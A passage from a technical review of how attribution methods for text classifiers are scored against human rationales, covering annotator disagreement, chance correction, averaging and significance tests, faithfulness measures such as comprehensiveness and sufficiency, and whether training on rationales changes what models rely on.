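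Human agreement can still help explain a low score. Two annotators had an intersection-over-union of 0.73 on 100 news articles about forced labour. On the four types of evidence that Brandl and Eberle tested, the four models reached kappas of only 0.12 to 0.48. Disagreement between annotators is unlikely to explain scores as low as 0.12, but it may explain a good part of the gap on the climate claims.

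A model can also exceed the human ceiling. If the correlation between two annotators is 0.46, an explanation that matches the consensus perfectly has a correlation of √0.46 = 0.68 with either of them. This is higher than 0.46 because only the annotator's side of the comparison is noisy. Something similar happens on HateXplain, where Muscato and colleagues report an intersection-over-union of 0.35 between annotators. This corresponds to an average F1 of at most 0.52, while their best models, trained on human rationales, reached 0.65 to 0.68. The models predict the typical marks better than one person predicts another's, but this isn't evidence that they understand hate speech better than people do.

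A fair comparison leaves out one annotator at a time and scores both that annotator and the attribution against the others. With three annotators and a pairwise correlation of 0.46, the left-out annotator would score 0.54 on average, and a perfect, noise-free explanation would score 0.79.

### Noise or legitimate difference

Spearman's formula treats every departure from the consensus as error, and some departures clearly are. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports that two researchers checked 597 HateXplain posts that a model had apparently misclassified and judged 335 of the labels problematic. HateXplain annotators highlighted words to justify the majority label, so a wrong label leads to a rationale for the wrong category. But the researchers examined only posts on which the model disagreed with the label, so their result doesn't give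 an error rate for the whole dataset. Many of the cases also concerned the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, where the researchers' judgement may be one of several reasonable ones.

An example from Muscato and colleagues looks more like reasonable disagreement. Three people read a 16-word post attacking immigrants and liberals. Two called it hate speech, and the third called it offensive. The word "idiot" is a good reason to call a post offensive but a weaker reason to call it hateful. Only the third person marked the word, so a majority vote removes it.

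The majority vote keeps six of the 16 words, while the union of everyone's marks has nine. A third option, the soft rationale, gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, here 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0. The choice of reference also changes the chance level. A random selection of the same size as the reference has an expected F1 of 0.38 against the majority and 0.56 against the union, so raw scores against the two are not comparable.

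Muscato and colleagues trained models on each kind of rationale and concluded that softer rationales generally gave better results. The table shows their results for training a model's attention to match human marks. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are two ways to penalise the difference between the attention and a soft rationale.

| Rationales used in training | English: token F1 | English: AUPRC | Portuguese: token F1 | Portuguese: AUPRC |
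|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, with KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Soft, with cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

These figures support soft rationales only weakly. The best soft version leads in English, but the majority vote leads in Portuguese, and the choice of penalty matters more than the choice between majority and soft rationales. In English, training on randomly sampled tokens gave almost the same F1 as training on the majority vote. Muscato and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so a lead of 0.03 could be due to chance in training. They found no statistically significant difference between the hard and soft metrics in English.

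Soft rationales are arguably a better reference for evaluation because they keep information that a majority vote discards. But we still can't tell from them whether a difference is noise or legitimate disagreement. A value of 1/3 may come from a careless click or from a view that a third of readers hold. Having the same people mark the same texts again some weeks later would help distinguish the two. If they repeat their own choices but still differ from one another, they legitimately disagree.

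Another approach is to check whether disagreement follows social groups. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited annotators from six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnicities, and collected one annotation per group for each text. On texts where all groups had chosen the same label, F1 between groups ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. Young Black annotators agreed least with the others on the two sentiment datasets, and white annotators generally agreed most. When each group was compared with randomly chosen annotations from the other groups, average F1 ranged only from 0.54 to 0.58.

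This design cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from group membership. With one annotation per group, researchers cannot tell whether two young Black annotators would agree with each other more than either agrees with an older white annotator. A group could also score lower because its annotators were less consistent or marked a different number of words. Having at least two annotators per group on every text would let researchers compare agreement within and between groups.

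Jakobsen and colleagues also conclude that models align better with older and white annotators. The 16 models they tested averaged an F1 of only 0.29 with layer-wise relevance propagation. The annotators marked 30% to 33% of the words on average, and the researchers set the length of each model's selection to match, so random selections would have scored about 0.3. The average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 0.054. Even if the models selected words at random, a group that marked 33% of the words would score about that much higher than one that marked 28%.

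## Averaging over texts and deciding whether a difference is real

A gap of 0.054 between groups of annotators or between attribution methods is a difference between averages over many texts. It can come from how researchers prepared the scores or combined the texts, and it can disappear with other texts, annotators or training runs.

### Choices made before any averaging

Language models split rare words into pieces, but people mark whole words, so researchers usually merge the pieces' attributions into one number per word. Suppose a word's two pieces have attributions of 0.5 and 0.1, and an unsplit word has 0.35. The split word ranks first if we take the highest value (0.5) or the sum (0.6), but second if we take the mean (0.3). Mihaila takes the highest value. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues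 (2022) leave the pieces separate because averaging them would mean assuming that the model treats a word as a single unit.

Leaving subword pieces separate counts a split word several times. In the short example, F1 was 0.50 with whole words. If the top-ranked word splits into three pieces that all stay at the top, the text has six marked tokens, the top six contain four of them, and F1 rises to 0.67. If the marked word in 12th place splits instead, the top six contain only two marked tokens and F1 falls to 0.33. This matters most for hate speech, where annotators mark slurs that are often rare enough for the tokenizer to split.

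The toolkit ferret, which computes attributions and scores them against human rationales, handles several other choices in its code:

- It can drop the first and last tokens, which for BERT are special markers rather than words. In a sentence pair, BERT has another marker between the sentences, which this step leaves in.
- It can set negative attributions to zero before computing AUPRC.
- It computes AUPRC by joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, which gives 0.57 for the short example instead of the AP of 0.61.

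Together, the last two choices can give a high score to an explanation with no information left. If every attribution is negative, setting them all to zero ties all 20 tokens. The curve then has only two points: a precision of 0.20 at full recall, and a precision of 1 at zero recall, which the software adds by convention. The area under the line between them is 0.60, which is higher than the example attribution's score, while AP would be 0.20. Attributions can all be negative in practice. Attanasio and colleagues show a tweet that a model correctly classified as misogynous although Integrated Gradients gave every token a negative value.

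Ties at the cutoff also need a rule. Mihaila prefers the earlier word. If a method gives most words exactly zero, this rule fills the selection with the opening words of the text, which helps only if people marked words there. Averaging the score over random tie-breaks avoids this bias.

### Averaging texts or pooling tokens

Suppose a dataset consists of the short example and a text of 400 tokens:

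| | Tokens | Marked | Selected | Hits | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short example | 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 400-token text | 400 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Both, pooled | 420 | 44 | 44 | 6 | 0.14 |

The average of the two F1 scores is 0.30, but the pooled F1 is 12/88 = 0.14. Pooling weights each text by its number of marked plus selected tokens, so the 400-token text gets 91% of the weight. The average estimates how well the explanation of a randomly chosen text matches the human rationale, which makes it more relevant to someone who reads one explanation at a time. The pooled score describes the overlap among all the words that the human or the model highlighted. ferret offers both and averages by default, whereas Mihaila reports pooled F1, so their scores are not directly comparable.

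Pooling is riskier for rankings because it compares attributions from different texts. Suppose two 20-token texts each have four marked tokens, and a method gives marked and unmarked tokens 0.9 and 0.5 in the first text, but 0.4 and 0.1 in the second. AUROC is 1 for each text but 0.75 for the pool, because the second text's marked tokens score below the first text's unmarked ones. Mihaila pools tokens for AUROC too. This may favour the trained network, whose outputs are probabilities, over methods whose scores change scale from text to text.

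Chance levels also have to be calculated separately for each text. In the 400-token text, a random selection of 40 tokens would contain four hits on average, so its corrected F1 is 0. The short example has a corrected F1 of 0.38, and the average of the two is 0.19. Pooling them and treating the result as one long text gives a corrected F1 of only 0.04.

Correcting a pooled score for chance can also make a useless explanation look good. One text might have 20 tokens, ten of them marked, while the long example has four marked tokens out of 200. If we select ten random tokens from the first and four from the second, we expect 5.08 hits in total. The pooled F1 is 0.36 and the pooled chance level is 0.06, which gives a corrected score of 0.32. This apparent agreement comes entirely from selecting more tokens where the person marked more, and the researcher set how many tokens to select from each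 text.

Averaging corrected scores can give too much weight to texts in which people marked nearly every word. If nine of ten words are marked and the explanation selects nine, its corrected F1 can only be 1 or −0.11. To give such texts less weight, one can add up the differences between score and chance over all texts, then divide by the sum of the differences between maximum and chance. For the two texts in the table, this gives 0.30/1.70 = 0.18.

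### Texts that have no score

Some scores are undefined when a person marked nothing or everything:

| Marked | Selected | F1 | Kappa | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| nothing | some tokens | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| everything | some tokens | above 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 1 |
| everything | everything | 1 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 1 |

Software often replaces undefined scores with a number without warning. In ferret, intersection-over-union is 0 when the human rationale and the model's are both empty, even though they agree completely.

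Suppose that in 20 of 100 texts the annotators marked no tokens and the attribution method selected none, and that the other 80 texts have an average F1 of 0.50. The dataset's average is 0.40 if those 20 texts score 0, 0.50 if we skip them and 0.60 if they score 1. That range is larger than most published differences between attribution methods.

Skipping texts with no human marks makes sense if the question is whether a method finds the right words. If the method decides how much to highlight, selecting nothing in an unmarked text is correct and should earn credit. In either case, the rule for skipping should depend only on the human marks. Otherwise, a method could gain by giving constant scores to the hard texts, as the rounded translation metric did.

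### Why the text is the unit

A dataset of 250 texts with 20 tokens each has 5,000 tokens but far fewer independent observations. People mark phrases, so neighbouring tokens tend to be marked or left unmarked together. With a fixed *k*, selecting one token also means leaving out another. An error in how the model processes a text may also make many of that text's attributions wrong.

Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tokens per text and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same text. The design effect is the variance of an average divided by what it would be if the tokens were independent. If *r* is 0.1, it is 2.9 for 20-token texts and 20.9 for 200-token texts. Treating the tokens as independent would make the margin of error too small by a factor of 1.7 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

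Sometimes even texts are not independent. Each premise in e-SNLI appears with three hypotheses, so it is safer to treat the three pairs as one unit.

### A paired bootstrap and a permutation test

Both tests are paired because the two attribution methods explained the same texts. Some texts are hard for every method, and taking the difference between the two methods' scores on each text removes much of the variation this causes.

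The paired bootstrap estimates how much the average difference would vary with other texts:

1. Score both methods on every text and subtract one score from the other.
2. Draw as many texts as the dataset contains, with replacement, keeping each text's two scores together.
3. Compute the average difference in this new sample. For pooled F1, add up its hits, marks and selections again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
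5. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The permutation test asks how often a difference this large would arise if the two methods were interchangeable:

1. Compute the observed average difference.
2. For each text, swap the two methods' scores with a probability of one half, and compute the average difference again.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
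4. The p-value is the share of results at least as far from zero as the observed one, counting the observed result itself.

Suppose method A's F1 minus method B's is 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.50, −0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.25 on eight texts. A is better on five texts and worse on one, and leads by 0.16 on average. Of the 64 ways to assign signs to the six nonzero differences, 12 give an average at least this far from zero, so the permutation test's p-value is 0.19. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.00 to 0.31, which makes the lead look more certain. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few texts, so the permutation test is more reliable here.

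Detecting a small difference between two methods takes many texts. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across texts, the margin of error falls to 0.03 only at about 384 texts. Comparing many methods also tends to produce false positives. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, and about three of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the methods were equally good.

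Published intervals also need checking. Mihaila gives 95% intervals for F1 without saying how they were computed. They are about ±0.03 on 436 film-review sentences and ±0.007 on 752 HateXplain posts. If the two datasets differed only in the number of texts, the HateXplain intervals would be about ±0.02, so the published ones may leave out much of the variation between posts.

### Other annotators and other training runs

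Resampling texts accounts for differences between annotators only if many people each marked a small part of the data, as is roughly true of e-SNLI, which had 6,325 annotators. If the same three people marked every text, adding texts would not average out their habits. A claim about readers in general would then need more annotators, and resampling the three people gives only a crude estimate of how much the result depends on who marked the texts.

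The same applies to training. Suppose the average difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.015 from the choice of texts and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one trained model, the total standard error is 0.025, and it would still be 0.02 with unlimited texts. With five models and the same texts, it falls to about 0.017.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, trained five models for each setting and reported the standard deviation of scores between them. For BERT on film reviews, the standard deviation of AP was at most 0.006. The test set had only 199 reviews, so if AP varied between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.10, the choice of reviews alone would add a standard error of 0.007, which the reported deviations do not include. Kamp and colleagues trained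 ten models but analysed only the one whose attributions differed least from the others. This avoids choosing an unusual model but doesn't show whether the ranking of methods would hold for the other nine.

### Do gradient or perturbation methods match people better?

Of the two studies with opposite rankings that Kamp and colleagues cite, the one by Atanasova and colleagues favours gradients and the one by Attanasio and colleagues favours perturbation. Kamp and colleagues also compare their results with Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, but that study tested only gradient methods. The four studies differ in almost everything else as well:

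| Study | Compared with | Model | Score | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | highlighted words in three datasets | BERT and two older networks | AP | mostly gradients |
| Ding and Koehn | nouns that agree with a verb or pronoun | three kinds of language model | pass or fail | SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients |
| Attanasio and colleagues | the researchers' own expectations | BERT | none | SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion |
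| Kamp and colleagues | highlighted words in e-SNLI | DistilBERT | agreement@k | at fixed k, LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Sampling-and-Occlusion removes words while varying their context.

Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT show that much depends on one processing step. Occlusion replaces each token in turn with a blank, and Shapley sampling averages a token's effect over random combinations of the other tokens.

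| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Plain gradient | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |

Gradient times input has the highest AP on all three datasets when the L2 norm combines the numbers for each token. With the mean, it falls below all three perturbation methods on e-SNLI and tweets. Zaman and Belinkov found the same pattern on e-SNLI for Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.473 with the mean and 0.633 with the L2 norm, while occlusion scored 0.547. Because they changed only how the numbers were combined, their result shows that this choice can determine whether a gradient method or a perturbation method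 scores higher.

Ding and Koehn found the opposite in a preliminary test, where the norm did much worse. Their task probably explains this. They trained a language model's final layer to predict, for example, whether the next verb is singular or plural. An attribution passes if the highest-scoring noun with the same number as the predicted verb outscores every noun with the other number. Both kinds of noun may influence the prediction strongly, one for it and one against it, and the norm discards the sign that distinguishes them. By contrast, someone highlighting words in a sentence pair may mark both the words that support a prediction and those that count against it.

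Part of the disagreement comes from naming. Ding and Koehn ranked Integrated Gradients above the "vanilla" gradient, which Kamp and colleagues note is contrary to their own result. But Ding and Koehn's vanilla method multiplied the gradient by the input, so it corresponds to what Kamp and colleagues call Gradient-times-Input, which did poorly in both studies.

The evidence from Attanasio and colleagues is much weaker than a ranking suggests. They discuss seven short texts, at least four of which they wrote themselves, and leave a study with human annotators to future work. The model wrongly classified one of the texts, "You are a smart woman", as misogynous. SHAP gives "woman" a score of 0.78 and every other word a score near or below zero. The plain gradient gives "woman" 0.27 and "smart" 0.25. SHAP's explanation is clearer, but both methods rank "woman" first, so their AP would be the same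 if a person had marked only that word. Integrated Gradients ranks "woman" fourth of five.

These results conflict less if we separate gradient methods that keep the sign from those that discard it. Signed versions agreed poorly with human highlights in all three studies that scored them, and Integrated Gradients was also the least convincing method in Attanasio and colleagues' examples. The plain gradient, which Zaman and Belinkov computed from absolute values, did well in the same three studies. It remains unclear whether unsigned gradients generally beat perturbation methods.

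The ranking of attribution methods can change with both the model and the data. With a convolutional network instead of BERT, Atanasova and colleagues found that LIME scored higher on film reviews (0.125) than gradient times input with the L2 norm (0.113). Mihaila used BERT throughout and found that LIME had a higher F1 than Integrated Gradients on film-review sentences (0.347 against 0.287) but a lower one on HateXplain (0.290 against 0.345). However, *k* was 3 for the sentences and 9 for the posts, so the data were not the only difference.

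None of these studies varied the task, model, treatment of signs, score and *k* together. They used different versions of the perturbation methods, and nobody has isolated the effect of the methods' settings, such as how many altered texts LIME samples. A study with three datasets, two models, two treatments of signs and two scores would have 24 combinations. It would need only six sets of attributions per method, since researchers can change the treatment of signs and the score after computing the attributions. Paired tests on the same texts could show which of these choices reverses the ranking.

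## Testing whether agreement says anything about the model

Such a study could show which attribution method agrees best with people, but not which one best describes the model. Besides being reliable, a measurement has to be valid, which means it measures what its users think it measures. An agreement score can be repeatable, well above chance and statistically significant without being a valid measure of what a model relies on. It compares an attribution with an annotation made by people who never saw the model, so the words the model relies on can affect the score only through a faithful attribution.

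### What a high or low score can mean

| | Attribution highlights the marked words | Attribution highlights other words |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the marked words** | High score, and the explanation is right | Low score, although only the attribution is at fault |
| **Model relies on other words** | High score that hides a shortcut | Low score, which may correctly expose a shortcut |

The score shows which column of this table a case falls in, but not which row. The attribution may also be wrong in the bottom right cell, since it can highlight words that the person didn't mark and the model didn't use.

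An agreement score is weaker evidence about what the model relied on when the attribution method often highlights marked words that the model ignored. Suppose a model relies on the marked words in 80% of texts. An attribution method highlights them in 90% of those texts, but also in 60% of the others, because it tends to favour content words. A high score raises the probability that the model relied on the marked words from 80% to only 86%, while a low score reduces it to 50%.

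### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To find out which row a text belongs in, researchers change the text and record how the model's output moves. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of this kind for ERASER. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for a text *x*, and let *r* be the tokens that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

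sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes much less confident without the selected tokens. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means that the selected tokens alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text does.

Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 for the short example. Removing the attribution's top four tokens lowers the probability to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. Keeping only those four gives 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. If removing the top four tokens had lowered the probability only to 0.89, comprehensiveness would be 0.01, but token F1 would still be 0.50 because its formula doesn't use the model's output.

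For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Muscato and colleagues list newer "soft" versions that use continuous scores directly.

### Human-like and faithful methods in ERASER

ERASER's results show how much agreement and faithfulness can differ. The table lists each attribution method's comprehensiveness alongside the method that agreed best with human rationales.

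| Dataset | Highest AUPRC | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | attention | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | attention | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | attention | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | LIME | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | attention | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | attention | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
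| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention agrees better with people than LIME does (an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME has the higher comprehensiveness. On all five datasets where attention agreed best with people, it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. On MultiRC and CoS-E, removing the words with the most attention changed the prediction little more than removing random words did. Choosing the method that agreed best with people would therefore have meant choosing the least faithful one on five of the seven datasets, at least as measured by comprehensiveness.

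The two properties don't always conflict. On e-SNLI and FEVER, LIME leads on both. But LIME has an advantage in this test because it is a perturbation method and computes nearly what comprehensiveness measures. The results for Evidence Inference and BoolQ are weak evidence, since the models classified poorly and no method changed their predictions much.

### Human rationales under the same tests

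Carton and colleagues ran these tests on six datasets and found that human rationales often do not do well, which suggests that people do not always mark the words a good model needs. For RoBERTa, their most accurate model, the comprehensiveness of human rationales was only about 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, both much simpler models.

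Their examples show several reasons for this. Carton and colleagues reverse the sufficiency scale, so 1 is the best value here:

- One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0 and comprehensiveness 0.001, because the other attack was enough for the same prediction.
- In a sentence pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which contradict each other. Sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that these two words settle the question.
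- A harmless comment had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so almost any selection would look sufficient.

The rationale is incomplete in the first example, while the other two show problems with the model. A poor result on these tests therefore doesn't prove that the annotators chose the wrong words.

Carton and colleagues correct for the model's default prediction by also measuring its output for an empty text. If the classifier for the short example gave an empty text a probability of 0.50, no selection could lower the probability by much more than 0.40. Dividing the comprehensiveness of 0.30 by 0.40 gives a corrected value of 0.75. The method resembles a chance correction, with the empty text as the zero point.

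### Problems with deletion

A text with words missing is unlike the model's training data, so the model's output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing words mattered. Carton and colleagues tested this by training models on rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, these models classified rationales more accurately than models trained on full texts did. This suggests that human rationales looked insufficient partly because the input was unfamiliar. On MultiRC, even the model trained on full texts was more accurate on rationales alone than on full texts.

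In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed the sufficiency of human rationales for four small language models on six datasets. With the rationale alone, BERT was generally less confident, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident. The researchers conclude that sufficiency mainly measures how the rest of the text affects the prediction. This text can support the label or distract from it, so the same rationale gets different scores from different models.

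The result also depends on what replaces the removed words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and compared the model's remaining confidence with its confidence after keeping each of 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, which averages 50% for an uninformative explanation. They deleted the other tokens in one version of the test and replaced them with tokens from other texts in another.

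Attention from a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI had a win rate of 86.4% after deletion and 42.6% after replacement. For a Qwen model on the same data, the win rate was about 77% with either method, which is much better evidence of faithfulness. Across seven language models and four tasks, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether attention met the researchers' 55% threshold in five of 28 cases.

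Some explanations also did worse than the random selections. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. Half of the 18 had win rates of 45% or more. The lowest was 29.5%, for gradients from GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

Basu and Chakraborty then compared faithfulness with agreement. For three models on e-SNLI, they correlated each text's win rate with the intersection-over-union between the attribution and the human rationale. All three correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a strong relationship between these scores is unlikely.

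The true relationship could still be moderate if the scores are noisy. If each score had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.09. The large differences between deletion and replacement suggest that win rates, at least, are far from a perfect measure of reliance. But these results give no reason to treat a high agreement score for one text as evidence that its explanation is faithful.

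### Heart ultrasound: overlap against dependence

The most thorough test of whether agreement reflects what a model uses comes from medical imaging. Han and Kim, who also wrote the DNA study, examined two models that estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Both models take a 32-frame ultrasound clip. One is a transformer, and the other is a convolutional network, which was more accurate. Experts had traced the left ventricle in two frames of each clip, and these tracings stand in for the human rationale.

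Han and Kim measured overlap as the share of the highlighted region that falls inside the tracing. They then measured how much each model depends on the ventricle:

1. Divide each frame into a 7 × 7 grid and fill the cells that contain the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This removes the structure but keeps the brightness similar.
2. Do the same to an equally large control region outside both the tracing and the highlighted region.
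3. Compare how far the two changes move the prediction.
4. Repeat the test on the highlighted cells outside the tracing, in case the attribution has found something useful that the experts did not trace.

| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control region | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
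| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC for predicting dependence from overlap | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two models' overlap scores in adults differ by 18%, while their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks the models correctly but greatly understates the gap between them. This comparison is slightly biased against overlap, which cannot exceed about six times chance in adults, whereas the ratio of effects has no upper limit.

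The last two rows are harder to explain away. In the 62% of cases where the transformer's prediction did not depend on either region, its attribution still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, almost as much as usual. The AUC is AUROC computed over cases instead of tokens, and it measures how well overlap identifies the cases where the model depends strongly on the ventricle. The transformer's AUC is 0.52, so its overlap scores are barely better than chance at this, while the convolutional network's are somewhat informative.

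Measurement noise doesn't explain the low AUCs, because two independent rounds of replacements gave reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.98. The models are also unlikely to have used something the experts had left out, since the highlighted region mattered without the ventricle in only 3.3% of the transformer's cases and 4.8% of the convolutional network's.

The comparison between adults and children shows why dividing overlap by the chance level is risky. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the image. After this division, overlap was higher for children, although the model depended less on the ventricle in children's images. If the maximum overlap is 1, the usual chance correction gives 0.63 for adults and 0.53 for children, which ranks the two groups in the same order as the dependence test.

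The result of a replacement test also depends on how much of the input is replaced. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two traced frames, the effect was no larger than for the control region (0.0173 against 0.0182). The other 30 frames still contained the same information, much as the unmarked attack did in the Wikipedia comment, so this result doesn't show that the model ignores the ventricle.

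Han and Kim recommend reporting the AUC alongside overlap, partly because it varied one-eighth as much between training runs. That argument is weak because they repeated training only for the transformer. Its AUC was about 0.51 every time, which is roughly chance, so it was stable because it contained no information.

These two vision models, then, could depend little on a region even when their attributions overlapped it well above chance. Han and Kim say that rationale overlap in text has the same structure. The logic does carry over, but the numbers may not. They used a different attribution method for each model, so the gap in overlap may partly reflect the methods. The ventricle also appears in roughly the same part of every clip, so an attribution could score well by always highlighting that part. This is harder in text, where the position of the marked words varies.

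A similar test for text would replace the words people marked, compare the effect with that of replacing the same number of unmarked words, and check whether token F1 predicts which texts show a large difference. Basu and Chakraborty report similar correlations, but for the words the attribution selected rather than the words people marked.

### Does training for agreement improve the model?

If agreement reflected sound reasoning, training a model to agree with people should make it better, particularly on new kinds of text. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with sentiment classifiers by adding a penalty for differences between an attribution and the human rationale. The training objective was

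classification loss + λ × explanation loss,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They also tried a constrained version, which forces the explanation loss close to its minimum. To check whether the model itself had changed, they computed attributions with methods that the training had not targeted. One of these, DecompX, traces each token's contribution through all layers of the network.

The table shows averages over 15 training runs. AUROC is for sentences like those in the training data, and F1 is for classifying two other kinds of review.

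| Training | AUROC, top-layer attention | AUROC, attention across layers | AUROC, DecompX | F1, full film reviews | F1, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.575 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.578 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Penalty on attention across layers | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.574 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Constraint on top-layer attention | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.568 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
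| Constraint on attention across layers | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.813 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

Training with a penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the human rationales, but agreement hardly changed for attention across layers or for DecompX. The model had learned to put its top-layer attention on the words people had marked, while its lower layers worked much as before. A paper that reported agreement only for top-layer attention would have presented this as a large gain in human-like reasoning.

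Classification of new kinds of text improved slightly. The gain on film reviews was 2.1 points, only about 1.6 times its standard error, and part of it came from fewer bad training runs.

Agreement on these sentences rose for every attribution method in two of the constrained models, the one with the constraint on attention across layers and one with a constraint on gradient times input, which the table omits. This suggests that both models did rely more on the marked words. Both also classified all four external datasets worse than the model trained on labels alone. This may be because the rationales were incomplete, since a heuristic produced them from phrase-level sentiment ratings. Unmarked words may also help with classification. The study covers only one model and one task, but it is evidence against the assumption that more reliance on marked words makes a classifier more robust.

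Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, asked whether the gains come from the human content of the rationales at all. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, on sentiment, hate speech and stance. They taught some models to attend to the words people had marked and others to attend to an equal number of randomly chosen words, taken from the unmarked ones where possible.

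Both kinds of training helped most when there were only 100 or 200 training texts, and random words often helped about as much as human rationales. The researchers suspect that the extra objective adds noise, which keeps the model from memorising the training data. To check this, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be learned by memorising them. Ordinary models began to memorise the labels after 70 to 100 steps, but models with either kind of attention training did not.

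Human rationales had a clear advantage in one experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the sentence-ending punctuation in some of them, using exclamation marks for positive reviews and question marks for negative ones. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed. The table shows BERT's F1 for one of the five loss functions.

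| Attention training | 25% of reviews modified: reversed test | 25% modified: unmodified test | 75% modified: reversed test | 75% modified: unmodified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Random words | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Human rationales | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The random words never included the planted punctuation, so both kinds of training drew attention away from it. Only the human rationales helped much, and with 75% of reviews modified, this held for four of the five loss functions. The models still relied heavily on the shortcut, scoring below the F1 of about 0.50 that guessing would give on the reversed reviews.

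Training on human rationales can therefore weaken a strong shortcut, but SHAP attributions matched human rationales no better after training, even where the model's behaviour had clearly improved. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, agreement rose with little sign of a change in what the model relied on.

### Asking a language model which words mattered

A language model can also name the words behind its own answer. Brandl and Eberle asked four models to classify a text and then list the relevant words. On English film-review sentences, kappa between the models' lists and human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, higher than for news articles or climate claims. Gemma 3's lists matched human rationales best overall, but it classified the news articles least accurately on average, so naming the words that people would mark is apparently a different skill from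 classifying the text.

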